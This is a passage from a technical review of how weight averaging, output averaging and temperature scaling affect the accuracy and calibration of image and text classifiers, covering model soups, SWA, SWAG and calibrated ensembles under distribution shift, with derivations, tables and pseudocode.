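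The variance term is never negative, so it can only favour the output average. It is small if the two models have similar logits, or if the soup puts nearly all its probability on one class. With two classes, the variance is p(1 − p) times the square of the difference between the two entries of Δf, where p is the soup's confidence. For the earlier endpoint logits of (2, 0) and (0, 3), Δf is (−2, 3). With β = 1 and α = 0.5, the variance term then adds 0.73 to the loss difference if the soup's confidence is 0.62, but only 0.06 if it is 0.98.

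The derivation has four steps.

1. For a single image, the difference in loss is approximately the difference between the two sets of logits times the slope of the loss with respect to the logits.
2. If the logits follow a roughly quadratic curve along the path, the averaged logits minus the soup's logits equal about α(1 − α)/2 times the second derivative of the logits.
3. By the chain rule, the curvature of the loss has two parts. One comes from the logits changing at a steady rate and equals a variance, and the other comes from the logits bending. Subtracting the variance from the total curvature leaves the effect of bending.
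4. Replacing the rate at which the logits change by Δf, their total change along the path, and averaging over images gives the formula.

The third step shows that the two terms are not independent. If the logits are exactly linear in α, the curvature of the loss equals the variance term, so the two cancel and both averages have the same loss. The soup is therefore better only when the loss is more convex in α than the disagreement between the endpoints alone would make it.

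### Fitting β instead of fixing it at 1

To test the formula, Wortsman and colleagues took 21 pairs of ViT-B/32 models that differed in learning rate, augmentation or seed, and evaluated each pair at eleven values of α on ImageNet and the five shifted sets. For every pair, α and test set, they applied temperature scaling using the test labels, choosing the β that gave the soup its lowest loss on that set.

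The formula's output correlated strongly with the true difference in loss and the difference in error rate when β was fitted and models fine-tuned at the very high learning rate of 10⁻⁴ were excluded. It also generally had the same sign as the loss difference. It predicted the difference in error rate far less well when β was fixed at 1.

Rescaling a model's logits changes its loss but not its error rate. Suppose a two-class model is right on 80 of 100 images. Its loss is 0.93 if it gives every prediction a confidence of 0.99, and 0.50 if it gives every prediction 0.80, with the same 20 errors. With unscaled logits (β = 1), a gap in loss between the soup and the output average can therefore come from a difference in scale as well as from different predictions. Fitting β removes much of the part due to scale.

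This does not show that calibration makes soups more accurate, because β changes the loss that the formula describes but not the predicted classes. Wortsman and colleagues acknowledge that fitting β to the soup could bias the comparison of losses in its favour, but fitting β to the output average gave very similar results in their preliminary experiments.

"Model soups" uses β, the factor that scales the logits, in one other place, the "learned soup", which fits β and the mixing coefficients together by minimising loss on held-out images. Without β, changes to the coefficients could lower the loss by correcting the soup's confidence instead of its errors.

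### Averaged weights that are better calibrated

Earlier work did find better calibration in single networks at the centre of a region of weight space. Wortsman, Horton and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Neural Network Subspaces*, trained a line of networks from scratch, starting with two random endpoints. For each batch of images, they picked a random α, computed the loss of the network at that point on the line, and used its gradient to update both endpoints. A penalty kept the two weight vectors close to perpendicular. They also trained higher-dimensional versions with more endpoints.

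The network at the centre had a lower ECE than one from standard training, both for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and for the midpoints of lines trained on ImageNet for 100, 200 and 300 epochs. As in *Model soups*, the ECE values appear only in plots. After 100 epochs on ImageNet, the ResNet-50 line was slightly less accurate than standard training, although its midpoint was better calibrated, whereas soups improved accuracy without improving calibration. The line was more accurate than standard training only when both were trained for longer.

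When a line is learned, training measures the loss of networks all along it, including close to the midpoint, and moves the endpoints to reduce that loss. In a soup, each endpoint comes from its own fine-tuning run, and no training step evaluates the averaged network. The good calibration of the learned line's midpoint is therefore a result about a training method, and we can infer little from it about averaging models that already exist.

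Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) is closer to a soup because it averages networks that training did not optimise as a group, although they all come from one run. In *A Simple Baseline for Bayesian Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Maddox, Garipov and colleagues (2019) continued training with a high constant learning rate, which kept the weights moving around a good solution, and averaged weights taken at regular intervals. For a second method, SWAG, they fitted a Gaussian distribution around the SWA weights, drew 30 networks from it and averaged their predicted probabilities. The difference between SWA and SWAG therefore shows how averaging weights compares with averaging the outputs of networks drawn from around that weight average.

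The last three rows are for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10, which has similar classes but different images. STL-10 includes monkeys, a class absent from CIFAR-10, and this raises every ECE in those rows. All ECE values are percentages.

| Test data and network | Accuracy (%), standard → SWA | ECE, standard | ECE, SWA | ECE, SWA with temperature | ECE, SWAG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
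| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 93.2 → 93.6 | 4.8 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | 95.5 → 96.1 | 2.6 | 2.0 | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 96.4 → 96.5 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 73.2 → 74.3 | 18.7 | 15.1 | 2.9 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PreResNet-164 | 78.5 → 80.2 | 10.1 | 7.0 | 1.8 | 5.9 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 80.8 → 82.4 | 4.8 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | 77.8 → 78.6 | 5.5 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
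| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 78.4 → 78.9 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| STL-10, VGG-16 | 72.4 → 71.9 | 21.5 | 20.8 | 20.9 | 14.6 |
| STL-10, PreResNet-164 | 75.6 → 76.0 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| STL-10, WideResNet | 76.8 → 77.5 | 15.6 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 10.2 |

SWA lowered ECE in nine of the eleven rows. In the other two, the WideResNet on CIFAR-100 and the ResNet-152 on ImageNet, ECE rose by 2.1 and 1.3 points even though accuracy also rose.

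SWAG had a lower ECE than SWA in ten of the eleven rows, and their accuracies differed by at most half a point. This agrees with the soup experiment, and the SWAG and SWA numbers are published. The two comparisons differ in one respect: the soup experiment averaged logits, while SWAG averages probabilities, which cannot make the mixture more confident on average than its members.

The size of the advantage depends on the data. On CIFAR and ImageNet, SWA with a single temperature had a lower ECE than SWAG in five of eight rows, while using one network instead of 30. On STL-10, a temperature fitted on CIFAR-10 data barely changed ECE, while SWAG lowered it by 4 to 6 points.

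The ECE tables in Maddox and colleagues have no row for standard training with temperature scaling, so they can't show whether SWA's calibration gain over standard training remains after temperature scaling. *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024) made that comparison with ResNet-18 networks, using a running average of the weights that favours recent ones. The figures are percentages, with standard training first and the average second.

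| Test data | Accuracy | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.5 → 95.0 | 3.6 → 2.0 | 2.0 → 1.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.8 → 76.3 | 11.8 → 9.5 | 4.7 → 3.1 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 63.7 → 65.8 | 12.6 → 8.9 | 3.4 → 3.6 |

The paper concludes that the benefit of averaging seems to be "orthogonal" to that of temperature scaling. The CIFAR-100 results support this, but on Tiny-ImageNet the gain from averaging disappears after scaling. The CIFAR-10 row is doubtful because 1.99 ± 0.18 appears twice, for the unscaled average and for the scaled standard network, and one of the two may be a copying error.

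### Whether the accuracy gain needs better calibration

Accuracy rose in the soup experiment but calibration did not improve, so the gain did not require better calibration. The two SWA rows in which accuracy and ECE both rose provide numerical evidence for the same conclusion.

This conclusion concerns the calibration of the finished average. It does not show that the relative scale of the ingredients is unimportant, since models that differ only in their seed have nearly the same scale. Calibration could still account for part of the accuracy gain in other kinds of averaging, such as WiSE-FT.

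### Why averaging with the zero-shot model may differ

Two models that differ only in their seed are about equally overconfident, so averaging them improves calibration only if accuracy rises by more than confidence does. WiSE-FT also benefits because one of its endpoints, the zero-shot model, is better calibrated. If one treats Oh and colleagues' ECE values on shifted data as overconfidence, this alone reduces overconfidence by about 7 points relative to the fine-tuned model at α = 0.5.

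The accuracy gains differ too. The soup of two seeds was 1.4 points more accurate on shifted data than its ingredients, while accuracy at the WiSE-FT midpoint for ViT-B/16 was 7 points above the line between its endpoints. So the lack of a calibration gain in soups is consistent with the large drop in ECE that Oh and colleagues found when they averaged a fine-tuned model with the zero-shot one.

Soups, like WiSE-FT, pull the weights back towards the starting point. If k models have moved equally far from the start in perpendicular directions, their average lies at 1/√k of that distance, which is 0.71 for two models and 0.22 for 20. Models that differ only in their seed probably move in more similar directions, so averaging them has a smaller effect. This pull was evidently not enough to improve calibration in the soup experiment, possibly because the default starting point already has a last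 layer trained on ImageNet labels and so lacks the zero-shot model's confidence scale.

Wortsman and colleagues also combined the two methods by interpolating between soups and their starting weights, which further raised accuracy on shifted data. The soups lay beyond the accuracy curves that WiSE-FT traced for any single fine-tuned model. Wortsman and colleagues report only accuracy for these combinations, so the calibration of a soup mixed with its starting model would have to be measured separately from that of the soup itself.

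## Temperature scaling before and after averaging

In the soup experiment, averaging outputs improved calibration, unlike averaging weights. Output averages are also easier to analyse, and several papers examine how they interact with temperature scaling, mostly by averaging probabilities. An interpolated linear classifier averages logits instead, which affects confidence differently.

### What averaging does to confidence

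Let p and q be two models' probabilities for one image, and let α be the share of q. If the average predicts class k, then

(1 − α)·p_k + α·q_k ≤ (1 − α)·max_j p_j + α·max_j q_j,

because p_k can't exceed the largest entry of p, and q_k can't exceed the largest entry of q. The left side is the average's confidence and the right side is the mean of the two models' confidences. (Mathematically, this is the statement that the maximum is a convex function.) An average of probabilities is therefore never more confident than its members' mean, on any image or over a whole test set.

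The two sides are equal when the models agree on the top class, so all of the loss comes from disagreements.

Averages of logits don't obey this limit. In the following example, both models prefer class 1 and differ only on the runner-up.

| | Logits | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First model | 3, 2, 0 | 0.705 | 0.259 | 0.035 |
| Second model | 3, 0, 2 | 0.705 | 0.035 | 0.259 |
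| Average of probabilities | | 0.705 | 0.147 | 0.147 |
| Average of logits | 3, 1, 1 | 0.787 | 0.107 | 0.107 |

Averaging logits amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities for each class and rescaling the results to add up to 1. The geometric mean of 0.259 and 0.035 is 0.095, well below their ordinary mean of 0.147. The three geometric means add up to 0.896, and dividing by that sum raises the top class from 0.705 to 0.787.

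When two models choose the same class with confidence of at least 0.5, averaging their logits gives a confidence at or above the mean of their confidences. The log odds of class k are z_k − log Σ_{j≠k} exp(z_j), which is a concave function of the logits, so the averaged logits give class k log odds at least as high as the mean of the two models' log odds. The function that turns log odds into probabilities is also concave where the probability is above 0.5, so the inequality carries over to the confidences.

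Whether interpolating linear classifiers softens their predictions depends on how often the endpoints disagree on the test set and how often they confidently agree.

### Why calibrated members give an underconfident average

For averages of probabilities, the inequality has an awkward consequence. Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, prove that if every member and the average all have a mean confidence equal to their accuracy, the average can't be more accurate than its members are on average. The proof is a chain of three relations:

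accuracy of average = confidence of average ≤ members' mean confidence = members' mean accuracy

People average models because it usually raises accuracy. When it does, mean confidence cannot equal accuracy for both the members and their average. Suppose two models each have an accuracy and a mean confidence of 0.70, and their average has an accuracy of 0.76. The average's mean confidence is at most 0.70, so it is underconfident by at least 6 points. If the members instead have a mean confidence of 0.85, they are overconfident by 15 points and the average by at most 9. Averaging then appears to improve calibration, although in both cases it raises accuracy without raising mean confidence.

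Averaging the members' probabilities preserves a weaker kind of calibration. If each member's mean probability for every class matches that class's frequency, the average's mean probability does too, because means are linear. Averaging can still break confidence calibration, because confidence is the largest class probability and taking a maximum is not linear.

In *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, Rahaman and Thiery (2020) give a formula for the size of the effect with two classes. Let p be the predicted probability of class 1 and y the true label, 0 or 1. Their score is

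DC(p) = E[(y − p)² − p·(1 − p)],

the squared error minus what it would be if the predicted probabilities were true. It is zero for a calibrated classifier, positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. For two models p and q, their general formula reduces to

DC(average) = (1 − α)·DC(p) + α·DC(q) − 2α(1 − α)·E[(p − q)²].

The last term lowers the score whenever the models differ, so the average of two different calibrated models is never calibrated, even if averaging doesn't improve accuracy.

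With M equally weighted members that all differ equally from one another, the last term is proportional to 1 − 1/M. Two members produce half the effect of a very large ensemble, and four produce three quarters. Measurements by Rahaman and Thiery roughly follow this pattern, although they concern ECE with ten classes. They trained networks on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images using mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. ECE was 7.3% for one network, 12.4% for an average of four, 13.4% for eight and 13.9% for fifteen.

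Training with mixup can also cause SWAG to worsen calibration, although SWAG improved it for the overconfident networks discussed earlier. On CIFAR-100, averaging the probabilities of twenty SWAG networks trained with mixup raised ECE from 3.3% to 5.5%.

### The order of averaging and scaling

One can fit temperatures to the members before averaging or a single temperature to the average. Rahaman and Thiery compared the two approaches for networks trained on all of CIFAR-100 without mixup. Accuracy and ECE are percentages.

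| Model | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single network | 70.8 | 9.8 | 1.17 |
| Average | 78.4 | 5.9 | 0.782 |
| Single network, scaled | 70.8 | 2.1 | 1.07 |
| Average of scaled networks | 78.4 | 13.2 | 0.859 |
| Average, scaled afterwards | 78.4 | 3.4 | 0.770 |

Calibrating each network first produced the worst-calibrated model in the table. The inequality explains much of this. Mean confidence differs from accuracy by at most the ECE, so the scaled networks' mean confidence is at most 72.9%. Their average can't be more confident than that, so it is underconfident by at least 5.5 points.

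Averaging the unscaled networks lowers ECE from 9.8% to 5.9%. By the same argument, the average's mean confidence is at most 80.6%, only 2.2 points above its accuracy. Some bins must therefore be underconfident for ECE to reach 5.9%, so averaging lowered confidence too much for at least some predictions. In all of their experiments, the best temperature for the finished average was below 1, which raises confidence.

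A third option is to apply one shared temperature to all members before averaging, but choose it to calibrate the average. The members then stay somewhat overconfident, which makes up for the confidence that averaging removes. Rahaman and Thiery found that this worked about as well as scaling afterwards, and *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* found the same using one random seed. Scaling afterwards has the advantage that it can't change the average's predicted classes.

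*On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* also compared separate temperatures with a shared one on four kinds of data. The ECE values below are for averages of four networks in the first two rows and eight in the rest, with 5% of the training data held out to fit the temperatures.

| Data | No scaling | Separate temperatures | Shared temperature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 (images) | 0.009 | 0.013 | 0.005 |
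| NCI1 (molecular graphs) | 0.028 | 0.048 | 0.039 |
| Covertype (tabular data) | 0.003 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| AG News (text) | 0.021 | 0.042 | 0.021 |

Separate temperatures did worse than no scaling on three of the four datasets. The shared temperature helped on two, made no difference on AG News and hurt on NCI1. The NCI1 training set has only 3,288 graphs, so the 5% held out is about 164, and a temperature fitted on so few examples is unreliable. The harm was far greater with 0.1% of CIFAR-10, or 50 images, where the shared temperature raised mean NLL from 0.129 to 0.544. These averages misclassify about 4% of images, so a sample of 50 sometimes contains no errors. The best temperature for that sample is then zero, as Mattei and Loureiro showed.

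Wu and Gales found much less difference between scaling before and after averaging. On CIFAR-100, averages of LeNets, a small, old design, had an ECE of 3.2% with separate temperatures and 2.2% with one temperature applied afterwards. For Wide ResNets, the values were 1.9% and 1.8%. They chose temperatures by ECE instead of NLL. If they minimised the ECE of the average, which seems likely given how low these values are, their separate temperatures could compensate for the confidence lost in averaging just as a shared one does. In that case, whether the temperatures suit the average or the individual members matters more than when they are applied.

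When averaging logits, rescaling an endpoint's logits first only changes the effective mixing coefficient and the overall scale of the result, as shown earlier for WiSE-FT. Any model produced by scaling the endpoints first in last-layer WiSE-FT can therefore also be reached by choosing α and then a single temperature. This equivalence does not hold for probability averages, and it holds at best approximately for end-to-end interpolation.

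### Temperatures fitted on reference data

All the measurements so far use held-out data from the same distribution as the test data. Under distribution shift, accuracy usually falls, and the right temperature rises unless confidence falls just as much. Rahaman and Thiery observed this tendency within a single test set. They sorted the CIFAR-10 test images by distance from the nearest training image, using a representation learned without labels. Accuracy minus confidence fell steadily with distance, regardless of the amount of mixup. A single temperature is therefore a compromise between near and far images, and one fitted to reference data will probably be too low for data with more far images.

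For an overconfident network, a temperature fitted on reference data is above 1, so it correctly lowers confidence on shifted data, though perhaps not enough. This is consistent with Oh and colleagues' result for standard fine-tuning, where such a temperature removed much but not all of the error. An averaged model that is underconfident on reference data gets a temperature below 1, which raises its confidence. If the same model is overconfident on shifted data, this temperature makes its calibration there worse.

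Boulila, Varone and colleagues report a reversal of this kind in *Leakage-Aware Calibrated Decision-Level Fusion for Mental-Health Text Classification* (2026). They trained language models to classify Reddit posts as anxiety, depression, schizophrenia or suicidal ideation. Each model was overconfident and needed a temperature between 1.32 and 1.52. After scaling the models separately, they averaged the probabilities and fitted a second temperature to the average.

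On test posts from the same collection, an average of three models with different pretraining was slightly underconfident. A second temperature of 0.886 lowered its ECE from 0.0063 to 0.0033. The second temperature was below 1 for every average tested: 0.94 and 0.95 for three copies of one architecture trained with different seeds, and 0.83 for all twelve models. Larger or more varied groups needed more correction, which is consistent with the formula for DC. But the absolute errors are tiny, and the 95% interval for the improvement in ECE only just excludes zero.

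On SDCNL, a separately collected set of Reddit posts covering two of the four categories, the average was overconfident. The best second temperature was 1.50, which cut ECE from 0.066 to 0.033. Boulila and colleagues fitted this value on 892 SDCNL posts and tested it on 916 others, so the result does not measure how a temperature carried over from the original collection would perform. Carrying over 0.886 would still worsen calibration, because it raises confidence that was already too high. Boulila and colleagues recommend keeping the two-step procedure for a new domain but refitting its temperature.

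A temperature below 1 can still work under shift. Rahaman and Thiery tested an ensemble trained with mixup on CIFAR-10 images with added noise. The single networks had an accuracy of 59.4% and an ECE of 6.6%, and averaging them raised these to 64.6% and 15.1%. Scaling the average cut its ECE to 1.7%. If they fitted the temperature on clean images, as in their main experiments, it transferred very well to the noisy ones. The shift was mild, though, since single networks trained in the same way reached about 66% accuracy on clean images, around 7 points higher than on noisy ones, and the average was evidently still underconfident. A temperature below 1 fitted on reference data improves calibration if the average is underconfident on the shifted data and harms it otherwise.

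Temperatures fitted on ImageNet transferred well for CLIP's zero-shot model but were too low for the fine-tuned one. Transfer must therefore worsen somewhere along the interpolation path, but results at the endpoints alone are not enough to determine where.

### A fair comparison along the interpolation path

Comparing the unscaled average with the unscaled fine-tuned model can't show whether interpolation does more than change the scale of the logits. Neither can comparing an unscaled average with a scaled fine-tuned model. Each model on the path needs its own temperature, fitted on reference data, before one measures its calibration on shifted data:

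```
for alpha in 0, 0.05, ..., 1:
    theta = (1 - alpha) * theta_0 + alpha * theta_1
    T = temperature that minimises the NLL of theta
        on held-out reference images
    for each shifted test set:
        record accuracy, mean confidence, ECE and NLL
        of theta with its logits divided by T
```

If interpolation only multiplied the fine-tuned logits by a constant that depended on α, the fitted T would cancel that constant. ECE after scaling would then be the same at every α, even if ECE before scaling varied. A lower ECE after scaling at intermediate α therefore needs another explanation. It could be higher accuracy, which is why the procedure also records mean confidence. Fitting a second set of temperatures with the shifted labels would show whether anything beyond the overall confidence level has improved.

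The held-out images must not come from the fine-tuning set. The fine-tuned model gets nearly all of its training images right, so a temperature fitted on them would be too low for new images. The zero-shot model was not trained on those images, so it would not have this problem. The error in T would grow with α and could make averaging appear to improve calibration when it does not. Using a single T for the whole path would also be a mistake, because it would leave in place the differences in scale that the test is meant to remove.

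The early version of Oh and colleagues' paper comes close to this test, but only at α = 0.5, which isn't enough to show the shape of a curve over α. The full test would take little compute, because one could store the logits for each α and reuse them for every temperature.

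## Averaging models calibrated on reference data

Rescaling the two endpoints before averaging can change the average's predictions, unlike applying a temperature afterwards. In *Calibrated ensembles can mitigate accuracy tradeoffs under distribution shift*, Kumar, Ma and colleagues (2022) calibrated each endpoint on reference data before averaging and found that this made the average more accurate on shifted data.

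They combine a standard model, trained in the ordinary way, with a robust model, which is usually less accurate on reference data but more accurate on shifted data. In their ImageNet experiment, the standard model is fine-tuned CLIP and the robust model is zero-shot CLIP. In other experiments, the robust model is, for example, a pretrained network with only its last layer trained, or a model that gets no metadata such as location.

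### The method and its results

```
for each model f in (standard, robust):
    find the T_f at which the mean confidence of softmax(f / T_f)
        equals the accuracy of f on held-out reference data

average = ( softmax(standard / T_standard)
          + softmax(robust / T_robust) ) / 2
predict the class with the highest average probability
```

A binary search finds each T. Kumar and colleagues used only 500 held-out examples to fit the temperatures and no shifted data at all.

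They tested it on eleven natural shifts, such as satellite data from a new continent, bear species missing from the training set, and photos in place of sketches. The eleven shifts have nine reference datasets because three of them (ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet Sketch) share ImageNet as their reference.

| Model | Mean reference accuracy (%) | Mean shifted accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
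| Standard | 88.7 | 65.2 |
| Robust | 86.8 | 72.3 |
| Average of the two after calibration | 90.3 | 74.5 |

The average matched or beat its better member on eight of the nine reference sets and ten of the eleven shifted sets.

Some of this gain comes from averaging any two models. On six datasets with several training runs, averaging two calibrated robust models gave 76.2% on shifted data, and averaging a standard model with a robust one gave 76.5%. The mixed pair's advantage was larger on reference data, where it scored 91.8% against 89.7% for the two robust models.

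### Why adding calibrated logits can be optimal

Let r be the robust model's logits for an input and s the standard model's. Proposition 4.1 in the paper makes three assumptions:

1. Both models are calibrated on reference data in a strong sense. Among all inputs that receive the same logits from a model, each class occurs exactly as often as the softmax of those logits predicts.
2. The two models' outputs are independent given the label. Among images of lemons, for example, one model's logits carry no information about the other's.
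3. All classes are equally common.

The proposition then states that predicting the class with the largest r + s gives an error on reference data at least as low as any other rule that uses only r and s. The proof is short:

P(y | r, s) ∝ P(r | y) · P(s | y) · P(y) (Bayes' rule and independence)

∝ P(y | r) · P(y | s) / P(y) (Bayes' rule for each model)

∝ exp(r_y + s_y) (calibration and equally common classes)

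The class with the largest sum of logits is therefore the most probable given both outputs, so no rule based on those outputs is more accurate than choosing it. If some classes are more common than others, one first subtracts log P(y) from each class's sum.

For example, suppose there are two classes, and one model gives class 1 a probability of 0.8 while the other gives it 0.4. Multiplying the probabilities gives 0.32 for class 1 and 0.12 for class 2, so class 1 has a probability of 0.73 after normalizing. If both models give class 1 a probability of 0.8, the products are 0.64 and 0.04, and the correct probability is 0.94, which is higher than either model's because two independent pieces of evidence agree.

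Averaging the logits instead of adding them gives the same predictions but halves the logits, so the confidence in the second case stays at 0.8. Under these assumptions, a linear classifier interpolated at α = 0.5 would be underconfident even though both endpoints are calibrated, and the right temperature would be 0.5.

The independence assumption fits zero-shot and fine-tuned CLIP poorly, because an image such as a blurred lemon is hard for both models. The proposition also requires much stronger calibration than matching mean confidence to accuracy. Kumar and colleagues call their analysis stylized and rely mainly on their experiments. In those experiments they average probabilities instead of adding logits, and they found averaging somewhat more reliable on shifted data.

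### How a scale mismatch spoils an average

Calibration matters in this argument because summing the logits gives more influence to whichever model has larger ones. Kumar and colleagues imagine two calibrated models and multiply the standard model's logits by a large number M. This doesn't change the standard model's predictions, but as M grows, the sum's predictions become identical to them. The combination then does no better on shifted data than the standard model alone.

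A modest factor can be enough. In this example, the true class is class 1.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | Prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zero-shot logits | 2 | 1 | 0 | Class 1 |
| Fine-tuned logits | 1 | 1.6 | 0 | Class 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0 | Class 1 |
| Fine-tuned logits times 4 | 4 | 6.4 | 0 | Class 2 |
| Average using the multiplied logits | 3 | 3.7 | 0 | Class 2 |

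The zero-shot model's logit for class 1, the correct class, is 1 higher than its logit for class 2. The fine-tuned model's logit for class 2 is 0.6 higher than its logit for class 1, so averaging the two models' logits gives the correct prediction. Multiplying the fine-tuned logits by 4 raises the 0.6 difference to 2.4, and the average then predicts class 2. Any factor above about 1.67 would have the same effect.

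No temperature applied after averaging can repair this, because 3/T is smaller than 3.7/T for every positive T. The correction has to come before or during averaging. Dividing the fine-tuned logits by 4 to undo the multiplication works, as does lowering the mixing coefficient below about 0.29. Averaging probabilities instead of logits has the same problem. The average probability of class 1 is higher than that of class 2 with the original logits (0.49 to 0.41) but lower with the multiplied ones (0.37 to 0.58).

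Multiplying both models' logits by 4, however, does not change the predicted class. The average becomes (6, 5.2, 0), which still favours class 1, although the confidence in that class rises from 0.49 to 0.69. Kumar and colleagues likewise note that combining two models still works if both are miscalibrated by the same amount.

Fine-tuning CLIP can easily produce such a mismatch, because adaptation tends to widen the logit range. SaLS, the test-time correction by Murugesan and colleagues, would shrink (4, 6.4, 0) to the zero-shot range of 2, giving (1.25, 2, 0). Averaging that with the zero-shot logits gives (1.625, 1.5, 0), which makes the prediction correct again. The rescaling matches the two models' scales without calibrating either model.

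### How much calibration adds

Kumar and colleagues used the eleven natural shifts and three test sets that reverse a misleading correlation from the training data. Over all 14 sets, averaging probabilities gave a mean accuracy on shifted data of 73.1% without calibration and 74.7% with it. The corresponding accuracies on reference data were 89.4% and 90.0%.

The table compares these gains with how miscalibrated the members were before any scaling, measured as ECE in percent on reference data. The ImageNet row averages three shifted sets, and the last three rows are for the reversed correlations.

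| Dataset | Standard ECE | Robust ECE | Shifted accuracy (%), uncalibrated → calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Entity-30 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 64.6 → 64.7 |
| CIFAR-10 to STL-10 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 87.2 → 87.3 |
| ImageNet | 2.2 | 2.4 | 67.6 → 67.8 |
| Living-17 | 1.2 | 3.4 | 81.8 → 82.2 |
| Cropland | 1.5 | 3.5 | 90.9 → 91.3 |
| CelebA | 5.9 | 1.8 | 76.9 → 77.6 |
| Landcover | 6.7 | 1.3 | 59.5 → 60.8 |
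| iWildCam | 10.9 | 2.8 | 65.3 → 66.3 |
| DomainNet | 8.5 | 5.8 | 78.7 → 86.1 |
| MNLI | 9.0 | 8.2 | 72.4 → 73.2 |
| Waterbirds | 8.2 | 14.8 | 66.9 → 81.1 |
| CivilComments | 3.7 | 10.2 | 76.0 → 71.8 |

Nearly all of the mean gain comes from Waterbirds and DomainNet. The changes on the other sets almost cancel out because of a 4.2-point loss on CivilComments. Where both models already had an ECE below 4%, calibrating them changed accuracy by less than half a point.

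Waterbirds and DomainNet also seem to be the cases where the two members were miscalibrated in opposite directions. On Waterbirds, the robust model's error rate on reference data was 6.8%, so overconfidence alone cannot explain its ECE of 14.8%. The model must have been underconfident overall, and calibration made its logits larger. Calibration cut the standard model's ECE on the shifted images from 31.8% to 17.7%, which suggests that it made that model's logits smaller.

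On DomainNet, calibration lowered the standard model's ECE on shifted data from 29.5% to 13.6% but raised the robust model's from 1.8% to 5.5%, probably because it reduced the standard model's confidence and increased the robust model's. On MNLI, where the members had similar ECEs, calibrating them made little difference, as expected if their calibration errors were in the same direction.

When logits are averaged, rescaling the member models' logits only changes the effective mixing coefficient, so calibration is a way of choosing α. Another way is to choose the α with the highest accuracy on held-out reference data. Kumar and colleagues did this and got a mean accuracy of 72.1% on shifted data, lower than with equal weights and no calibration.

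In the ImageNet experiment, tuning α on the reference data raised the logit average's accuracy on ImageNet from 82.1% to 82.7% but lowered it on ImageNet-R from 73.1% to 64.7%. Tuning for accuracy gives more weight to the model that does better on the reference data, which is usually the standard one. Calibrating the models on the same data instead gave 73.7% on ImageNet-R, because calibration sets each model's scale by how reliable that model is, without comparing the two.

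### Miscalibrated members and an accurate average

The temperatures fitted on reference data did not calibrate the members on shifted data. Over the 14 datasets, the standard model's mean ECE after scaling was 1.6% on reference data and 11.3% on shifted data, and the robust model's was 2.3% and 6.8%. Without scaling, their mean ECEs on shifted data were 18.0% and 7.8%, so the temperatures helped the standard model considerably, but much of the error remained. Tu and colleagues found that temperatures transferred better for zero-shot CLIP, and in the ImageNet experiment its ECE on shifted data was indeed only 4.0% to 5.1% after scaling.

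The more confident model can even be the less accurate one. On Landcover, which tests land-type classification in Africa after training on the rest of the world, the calibrated standard model had a mean confidence of 72.0% and an accuracy of 55.7%. The robust model was less confident, at 66.0%, but more accurate, at 60.4%. Their average still reached 60.8% accuracy, because its accuracy depends on the models' relative confidence where they disagree.

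Proposition 4.2 gives conditions under which miscalibrated models still combine well. Suppose both models' logits are too large by the same factor on shifted data, so both need a temperature of, say, 2. The best combination is then r/2 + s/2, which predicts the same class as r + s. Or suppose the standard model's logits are all zero because the features it uses are missing from the shifted data. The sum then equals the robust model's logits. For any mixture of these two shifts, the proposition states that the sum is at least as accurate as either model, provided that the models' outputs are independent given the label and the classes are equally common.

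If the factors differ, so that the standard model needs a temperature of 4 on the shifted data and the robust model needs 2, the best combination gives the standard model's logits half the weight of the robust model's. The right relative scale is the one at which both models need the same temperature on the test data, whatever that temperature is. This matters more for the accuracy of the average than whether either model is calibrated. Calibrating on reference data approximates that scale without labels for the shifted data, and it works to the extent that the shift affects both models' confidence similarly.

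Kumar and colleagues report no ECE for the average, but their other figures put an upper bound on its overconfidence. An average of probabilities is never more confident than the mean confidence of its members. Over the eleven natural shifts, the calibrated members had mean confidences of 74.1% and 78.3%, so the average's was at most 76.2%, only 1.7 points above its accuracy of 74.5%. The standard model was overconfident by 8.9 points and the robust one by 6.0. These are means over datasets, and errors on individual datasets could be larger. By the same argument, the average was underconfident on reference data by roughly 2.5 points or more.

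### When a correlation reverses

The method fails when the standard model relies on features that predict the wrong label in the shifted data. In the Waterbirds training images, waterbirds mostly appear in front of water and landbirds in front of land, so a standard model learns to use the background. The shifted test measures accuracy on the worst-scoring combination of bird and background. MNLI, a language task, has a similar correlation between negation words and the label "contradiction". In CivilComments, mentions of a Christian identity correlate with non-toxic comments in the training data and with toxic ones in the shifted data.

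| Dataset | Standard (%) | Robust (%) | Calibrated average (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MNLI | 65.5 | 77.4 | 73.2 |
| Waterbirds | 60.4 | 88.1 | 81.1 |
| CivilComments | 56.8 | 84.2 | 71.8 |

The average falls between its members each time, as Proposition 4.3 predicts. In that proposition, the correct probabilities on shifted data come from α·r − β·s, where r and s are the robust and standard models' logits and α and β are positive constants (α is not the mixing coefficient here). The sum r + s therefore gives s the wrong sign. Temperatures are positive, so scaling by them can't reverse the sign. At most, it can shrink s towards zero, which leaves only the robust model's logits.

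This also explains why calibration could help on Waterbirds and hurt on CivilComments. When the correlation is reversed, reducing the standard model's influence helps. Calibration evidently reduced that influence on Waterbirds and increased it on CivilComments.

### Averages that work without calibration

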